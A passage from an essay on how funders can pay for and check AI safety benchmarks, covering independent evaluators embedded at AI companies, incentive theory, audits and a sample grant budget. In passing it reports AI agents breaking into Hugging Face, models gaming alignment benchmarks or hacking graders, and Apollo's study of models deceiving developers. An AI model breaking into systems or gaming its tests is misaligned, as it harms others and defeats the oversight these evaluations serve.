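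These results describe models from early 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the same correlations may not hold today. The estimates are also rough because they come from only 26 models. The correlation for the public ranking Chatbot Arena, for example, was 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.8, and the real uncertainty is larger because the sample includes related models from the same company. Kearns also found that a single dominant factor can split in two under a different statistical model, so the capability score may be partly a product of the method. However, Kearns didn't examine safety benchmarks, so the finding doesn't overturn the 2024 results.

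A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still measure something useful. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, though this improvement would probably have come without a funder's money. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, because developers can train models to do well on a test that has nothing to do with general capability. Cotra similarly wrote in September 2026 that it was hard to tell whether companies had simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks.

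The charge doesn't apply in the same way to dangerous-capability tests. The WMDP benchmark measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that a higher number meant a safer model, and found that more capable models did worse. A company that makes its model more capable will therefore usually make it look more dangerous on such a test, as it should. The company could still mislead people by testing the model half-heartedly and advertising its low score for dangerous capabilities.

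Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may present ordinary capability work as safety work to appeal to funders. They recommend reporting how closely scores on every new safety benchmark correlate with general capability, which would at least make it easy to spot a reasoning test relabelled as a safety benchmark.

### When the tested company controls the access

Companies benefit when an outside evaluator reports favourably on them, because the report can reassure customers and regulators. They can influence evaluators by paying them and by controlling what they can see and publish. The FrontierMath dispute was about a company that had paid for a test and held most of the answers. By autumn 2026 the debate had shifted to evaluators working inside the companies.

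That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, and Anthropic made a similar commitment. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out conditions for making such work credible: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, payment should not depend on the findings, and the evaluators should keep full editorial control.

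Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a first arrangement, which gives a team from METR employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their publications. The company can still require redactions.

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redactions can matter. METR took no payment for it, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, and its staff spent eleven weeks at the company. The evaluators disclosed that they could state their main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could accelerate other AI developers, which is also the objection to public benchmarks. That reason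 may be sincere, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets could give it too, and outsiders can't tell the difference. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares two of OpenAI's agreements with Anthropic's.

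| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for the November report | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Money | No payment for the November report, but free tokens | Apollo Research generally asks for a market rate | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing |
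| Limits on publication | Redaction of non-public information | Redaction of confidential information, and limits on using what employees say | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

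Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and concludes that the programme is welcome but doesn't meet Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

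The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious of these limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise inside a company, long before it releases a model. Under Transluce's terms, the board committee could learn of such a risk, but Transluce could not tell the public about it.

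An evaluator that refuses payment still isn't fully independent, because a critical report may keep it from being invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's written standard for independence can't deal with this pressure. He adds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies under its rules. His earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the movement of staff and money between evaluators, AI companies and charitable foundations. These gaps and ties create openings for influence, so philanthropic money isn't automatically neutral, but Bak-Coleman's examples don't establish that anyone changed a finding.

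### The case for company money

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research defends charging the companies it evaluates a fair market price until the field develops something better. The group refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from these companies, and keeps staff from working on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. Under this arrangement, the company that creates the risk pays to test for it, whereas a foundation that paid instead would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world.

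Companies can also provide things that a foundation can't buy elsewhere: engineers who know how to get the most out of a model, versions without safeguards, training records and unreleased models. They can also promise to use the finished test. An academic team with a grant may spend two years on a benchmark that no developer ever runs, whereas a company that commissions one for its own safety policy has a reason to run it on every new model.

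These advantages don't require the company to choose and pay its own evaluator. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The AI Safety Fund already pools company money, though the companies' own association now runs it. With a more independent pool, companies would no longer pay their evaluators directly, but each company would still decide what the evaluators could see. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore concentrates on the terms of access. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for escalating problems.

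## What a funder can check, when, and how payment can follow

Whoever pays for a test, someone has to decide if it was worth the money. This is hard to judge for most AI safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes many tasks in alignment research as "fuzzy", meaning they have no clear criteria for success and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. The paper is about research done by AI agents, but funders who read reports from human researchers face a milder version of the same problem. A benchmark looks like an exception because the funder can run it.

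The argument that benchmarks are a safe purchase has three premises: the funder can inspect the test on delivery, the features it inspects are a good guide to the test's value, and that value lasts long enough to repay the cost.

Part of the argument's appeal comes from mistaking a benchmark's scores, which measure AI models, for a measure of the benchmark itself. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to make a number go up. "Normal science" produces experiments and predictions that others can test. People evaluate conceptual research, such as working out how a threat might arise, mostly by thinking and arguing about it. A benchmark looks like the first kind because it produces numbers, but a funder needs the other two to judge it: normal science to find out whether the scores predict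 anything, and conceptual research to decide which skills matter for a catastrophe.

Funders can inspect a test on delivery, but inspection costs more and finds fewer faults than they might expect. OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench Verified involved 5,097 reviews, but at least 16 percent of the released tasks were still seriously faulty. OpenAI wrote that catching these problems took several extensive rounds of human labelling.

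The value may not last long either. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after releasing it. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for only four and a half months, until 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A short-lived test can still be worth buying, but it costs more per month of use. A $1 million benchmark that is useful for eighteen months costs about $56,000 a month.

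### When each property shows

| When | Property | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At delivery | The test runs | An outsider installs it using only the written instructions | Faults that appear only on other computers |
| At delivery | The tasks are solvable | The reference solutions pass and empty answers fail | Correct but unusual solutions that fail |
| At delivery | The graders agree | Two graders mark the same sample of answers | Mistakes that both graders make |
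| At delivery | Human baselines exist | The builder supplies records of who took part and for how long | Participants who don't resemble the people in the threat |
| Within months | Others get the same scores | A separate team repeats the published runs | A weak scaffold that both teams used |
| Within months | Publication hasn't inflated the scores | The builder compares public and private scores for newer models | Small gaps, unless there are hundreds of tasks |
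| After years | Scores predict real events | Researchers compare scores with attacks or accidents | Other causes of the same events |
| After years | The test improves decisions | The funder asks officials and companies what they did with the scores | What they would have done anyway |

Prediction of real events takes so long because serious events are rare. Suppose that major AI-assisted break-ins rise from two a year to four once models pass a certain score on a hacking test. With *T* years of records before the change and *T* years after it, the expected difference is 2*T* break-ins, with a standard error of about √(6*T*). The difference reaches 1.96 standard errors when

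2*T*/√(6*T*) = 1.96,

which gives a *T* of nearly six years. By then the benchmark would almost certainly be out of use. Experiments on real systems whose owners have agreed can provide an answer sooner, but somebody has to pay for them separately.

A funder therefore can't make most of its payment depend on the facts it cares about most, unless the builder can wait years for the money. It can still use those facts when the same team applies again. Clancy and colleagues point out that repeated dealings with a funder give a grantee a reason to protect its reputation, which partly makes up for the weak incentives in a grant paid in advance. This works best if the funder records what each benchmark was supposed to predict and checks the record before making the next grant.

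### What the checklists cover

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria for a good benchmark, covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. The team drew them up after interviewing more than twenty policymakers, developers, users and researchers. At least two team members scored each of 24 benchmarks and agreed on the result. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it and 5 for mentioning it without meeting it. The team considers an average of 10 reasonably good.

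The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy way to reproduce the original paper's results, and four more had one for only some of the results. Fourteen had no repeated runs or measure of statistical uncertainty. These problems are cheap to prevent. A funder can require a script that reproduces the published scores and pay someone outside the project for a day to test it.

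The choice of criteria limits what a high score means. Reuel and colleagues included a criterion only if the builder controls it, an outsider can assess it, and they and their interviewees agreed on it. They left out resistance to cheating and treat construct validity as an open problem because judging it would need close analysis by experts in each field. They also left out criteria for retirement, since nobody can assess how well a benchmark still in use will be retired. The checklist does include defining the capability and explaining how the tasks reflect it, but a builder can do both without showing that the explanation is true.

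All criteria count equally, so a benchmark can also score well without meeting some of the most important ones. A builder who fully meets ten of the fourteen design criteria and ignores the other four averages 150/14, or 10.7, which is above the mark for a reasonably good design. The four ignored criteria could be defining the capability, connecting it to the tasks, involving experts and including a human baseline. The team acknowledges that builders could collect points from the easy criteria, but replies that the result would still be better than a benchmark that met none. That is fair for a minimum standard, but the average score would be a poor way to choose between two grant applications.

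Other checklists fill some of the gaps. Bean and colleagues' checklist focuses on the argument that connects tasks to a capability, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist focuses on grading errors and shortcuts. Neither has a heading for upkeep, which BetterBench covers with items such as a named contact and regular checks that the code still works. A funder of dangerous-capability tests would have to adapt BetterBench, though, because it was designed for public benchmarks and gives credit for accessible test data. A builder who rightly keeps hazardous tasks private would lose points.

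There is some evidence that care in the visible parts of a benchmark indicates care in the rest. Across the 24 benchmarks, the design score had a correlation of 0.69 with a combined score for implementation, documentation and maintenance. But the same reviewers gave both scores, and the builders weren't paid for high scores. If payment depended on good documentation, careless teams would start to write good documentation too.

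### Paying for the parts that can be counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding measurable work can be worse than offering no reward. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. A benchmark builder paid for each accepted task could similarly put less effort into checking whether the tasks measure the right thing, because the funder can count the tasks but can't easily see that effort.

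In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between measured work, *m*, and unmeasured work, *u*. Pay is

*αx* + *β*,

where *x* is an imperfect measure of *m*, *α* is the bonus rate and *β* is a fixed sum. Both kinds of work are equally tiring, and the worker is willing to do a certain amount without any bonus. The unmeasured work is also essential, so the product is worthless if *u* is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best bonus rate is then zero. Any positive bonus makes an hour of measured work more rewarding than an hour of unmeasured work, so the worker does only the measured kind.

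Suppose a team on a fixed salary willingly works forty weeks and will divide them as the funder asks. Let the benchmark's value be the weeks spent writing tasks multiplied by the weeks spent checking their validity. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If the funder adds a bonus for each task, the team may work sixty weeks, but it spends them all on writing, so the value is 60 × 0 = 0.

In practice, the two kinds of work don't compete so completely. If the funder can measure *m* exactly and the team does some of both, the general formula for the best bonus reduces to

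*α* = *V*ₘ − *kV*ᵤ,

where *V*ₘ and *V*ᵤ are the values to the funder of another hour of measured and unmeasured work, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose another hour of task writing is worth $100 and another hour of validity work $150. If *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is 100 − 75 = $25 an hour, a quarter of what the task writing is worth. If *k* is 1, there should be no bonus.

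When measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, *k* is negative. For example, someone checking a grader has to read the models' attempts, and may notice that the models are succeeding without hacking anything. With *k* at −0.2, the best bonus rises to $130. Rewarding a team for careful checks on grading is therefore less risky for a funder than rewarding it for a large number of tasks.

Funders can also divide the work between different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two equally able workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with stronger incentives, and give the other the rest. For a benchmark, a funder could pay engineers for each working test environment and pay security experts a fixed salary to find out whether the scores match performance on real networks.

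Their analysis also applies to upkeep. Factory workers paid per item may neglect the machines. Fixed pay reduces this problem when the employer owns the machines, whereas workers who own them already have a reason to look after them. An academic team that keeps control of a benchmark and is publicly credited for it has some reason to repair it. A contractor that hands private tests to the European Commission has much less reason to maintain them, unless the contract pays for maintenance.

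The theory only partly fits research grants, because research teams have incentives besides the funder's money. Universities and journals reward publications, so a team on a fixed grant may still rush out a paper and a ranking of models. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat limits on competing activities as a substitute for a bonus when good work is hard to measure. The grant could, for instance, delay publication of the ranking until someone has read a sample of attempts from every model.

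### Prizes when quality is hard to specify

A prize depends on measurement even more than a bonus does, because the builder may get nothing if the result falls short. Clancy, who works at Coefficient Giving, and colleagues suggest that before choosing how to pay, funders ask whether they can describe the problem, specify what would count as a solution, and identify who could solve it. Safe AI is their example of a problem that a government can describe but can't specify a solution to.

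A funder can specify only part of a dangerous-capability benchmark in advance. It can require two hundred tasks, working graders and human baselines, but it can't write down a test that will show whether the benchmark is valid. When work is partly specifiable and the funder knows which teams are capable, Clancy and colleagues favour research contracts, joint ventures, or programmes whose managers can change direction as they learn. If the funder doesn't know which teams are capable, they suggest a relative prize, which goes to the best entry. SafeBench was a relative prize. Its judges had to decide which benchmarks were better than others, which is easier than specifying in advance exactly what makes a good one.

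An absolute prize goes to anyone who meets a stated target, so it needs a target that both sides can verify. If the target is only "a valid test of hacking ability", the funder can refuse to pay, and a court could not easily rule that the refusal was wrong. Builders will anticipate this and invest less, which economists call the *hold-up problem*. A funder can reduce the problem by choosing an independent judge and publishing the pass mark before the work starts.

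Late payment also excludes capable teams that have no savings. A builder who borrows $500,000 for two years at 10 percent interest has to repay $605,000, and would want a prize large enough to cover the interest and the risk of losing. Milestone payments help by paying the team as it reaches agreed points, but they too work only where the funder can specify what has to be finished. For a benchmark, that favours fixed payments for work on definitions and validity, and milestone payments for the parts that someone can count. The AI Security Institute's two-stage bounty combined a small early payment with a larger one on acceptance.

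### Whether adoption is a measure of success

A funder may judge a test by how many people use it, because adoption is visible within a year and the test's real value shows much later. Adoption is necessary, since a test that nobody runs can't inform a decision, but popular tests are often poor. BetterBench gave the widely used MMLU the lowest overall score of its 24 benchmarks, 5.5, and gave GPQA 11.0. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each reported results on both when introducing new models, without explaining the difference in quality. SWE-Bench Pro was also popular, though many of its tasks were broken.

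Developers can choose which scores to report without explaining why, so they may favour tests that are cheap, familiar or flattering. A bonus for adoption would encourage builders to make tests with those qualities. It would also penalise some of the most useful work, such as a secret test that one government institute runs on every new model, because that test has only one user.

Popularity doesn't necessarily harm a benchmark, though. Akhtar and colleagues found that heavily cited benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for the benchmarks' age. With only 60 benchmarks, they could have missed a modest effect.

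Low adoption of a public test is more informative than high adoption. If no developer or government has run the test after two years, the funder should find out why. When people do use a test, the funder can ask them which decision they used the score for, and whether a much higher or lower score would have changed it. If not, the test was not much use to them, even if they cite it often.

### What an audit costs

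OpenAI's two audits show roughly how much labour a thorough inspection takes. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews (138 tasks with six engineers each), and its audit of SWE-Bench Pro took 1,430 (286 tasks with five each). OpenAI didn't publish the hours or the cost. The AI Security Institute offered test builders £100–200 an hour, and skilled reviewers would probably charge about the same. The table estimates the cost by applying that rate to two guesses about how long a review takes.

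| Audit | Reviews | Cost at one hour each | Cost at three hours each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 828 | £82,800–165,600 | £248,400–496,800 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,430 | £143,000–286,000 | £429,000–858,000 |

These figures leave out training, computing and the second team that rechecked faults in SWE-bench Verified. Even without these costs, a full audit could easily cost more than a small grant for the benchmark itself.

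AI can reduce the cost of an audit. The cheaper review, by AI agents and one researcher, found about four-fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did. The automated filter that picked out those 286 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro cut the number of human reviews by 61 percent. Its selections were good, since OpenAI reports that "not broken" wasn't the most common human verdict on any of them. But nobody checked the other 445 tasks as closely, so the audit doesn't show how many faults the filter missed. The filter also used records of models' attempts, and a new benchmark has few of those.

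A funder that only needs to decide whether to accept a benchmark can audit a random sample. Suppose there are 200 tasks, the auditor reviews 60, and the benchmark passes if no more than six are seriously faulty. If 5 percent of all the tasks are faulty, it will pass about 99 percent of the time. If 20 percent are faulty, it will pass about 1 percent of the time. This assumes that the reviewers recognise a faulty task when they see one, which is why each task needs several of them. With five reviewers, two hours for each review and a rate of $200 an hour, the audit costs

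60 × 5 × 2 × $200 = $120,000.

A sample can't find every faulty task, so the builder still has to look for the same kinds of fault in the other 140.

### An invented $1 million grant

Suppose a foundation has $1 million for a benchmark of 200 hacking tasks similar to the one in the accounting firm. It could divide the money like this:

| Work | Sum | When the foundation pays | Condition |
|---|---:|---|---|
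| Definition, list of attack steps and five-task pilot | $100,000 | In advance | None |
| 200 tasks at $2,000 each | $400,000 | Half at the start, half after 50 tasks | The first 50 tasks run, and their reference solutions pass |
| Human baselines for 40 random tasks | $90,000 | As people complete them | Full records of who took part and for how long |
| Outside audit | $120,000 | Directly to the auditor | A report, whatever the verdict |
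| Acceptance payment | $40,000 | After the audit | No more than six faulty tasks in the sample of 60, and an outside team reproduces the scores |
| Validity study by a separate team | $130,000 | Fixed salaries | A published report, whatever the result |
| Upkeep | $120,000 | $5,000 a month for two years | The benchmark is still in use |

The foundation can stop after the pilot, having lost $100,000, or after the first fifty tasks, having lost $300,000. If it made ten such grants and ended three after the pilot, it would have $2.7 million left for other work. This protection works only if staff are willing to stop a project run by people they like and may want to fund again.

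Because of incidents during testing in 2026, the price of each benchmark task has to cover secure test environments. The baseline budget covers three professionals, each spending five hours on each of forty tasks at $150 an hour. Baselines for all 200 tasks would cost $450,000, nearly half the grant.

The acceptance payment is only 4 percent of the total because a larger one would push the builder to focus on passing the audit and neglect whatever the auditor doesn't check. If the benchmark fails, the foundation can use the $40,000 to have the auditor examine twenty more tasks after repairs. The builder can't choose a lenient auditor because the auditor works for the foundation. The builder also knows the pass mark from the start, so the foundation can't raise it later.

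The validity study is the weakest part of the budget. For $130,000, a small team could compare scores with the results of attacks on a few real systems, with their owners' consent, which is a reasonable start. A biology benchmark would need much more. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the participants' time alone would have cost over four times that amount.

The builder publishes 100 tasks, chosen at random, and keeps 100 private. Sixty of the private tasks are used regularly, which is enough to detect a gap of about 16 points between public and private scores. The other forty stay unused until they are needed to replace tasks that leak or prove faulty. Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden tasks in this way, along with regular updates.

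Upkeep costs $60,000 a year. If each attempt costs $10, five attempts at each of the 160 tasks in use cost $8,000 per model. Testing five new models a year would cost $40,000 and leave $20,000 for repairs and for answering users' questions. That isn't much, and it would not pay for a replacement benchmark.

The agreement also needs a rule for retiring the benchmark, which Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to write at the design stage. The foundation could start planning a successor when the best model solves half the private tasks, and stop using the benchmark to compare leading models when the top three each solve more than 90 percent. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 7 points a month at first, though copied solutions may account for some of the rise. At that pace, the best score would go from 50 to 90 percent in less than six months, so waiting until 90 percent to plan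 a successor would be too late.

Contamination or newly discovered faults should lead to repairs or withdrawal, whatever the best models score. If the tasks are still sound when the top models reach 90 percent, the benchmark has served its purpose as a warning, and the foundation should put the remaining upkeep money into harder tests or a study of real-world harm. The builder shouldn't make this decision, because every new model tested brings the builder more citations. After retirement, the builder can publish the private tasks that are safe to release, so outsiders can check the old scores.
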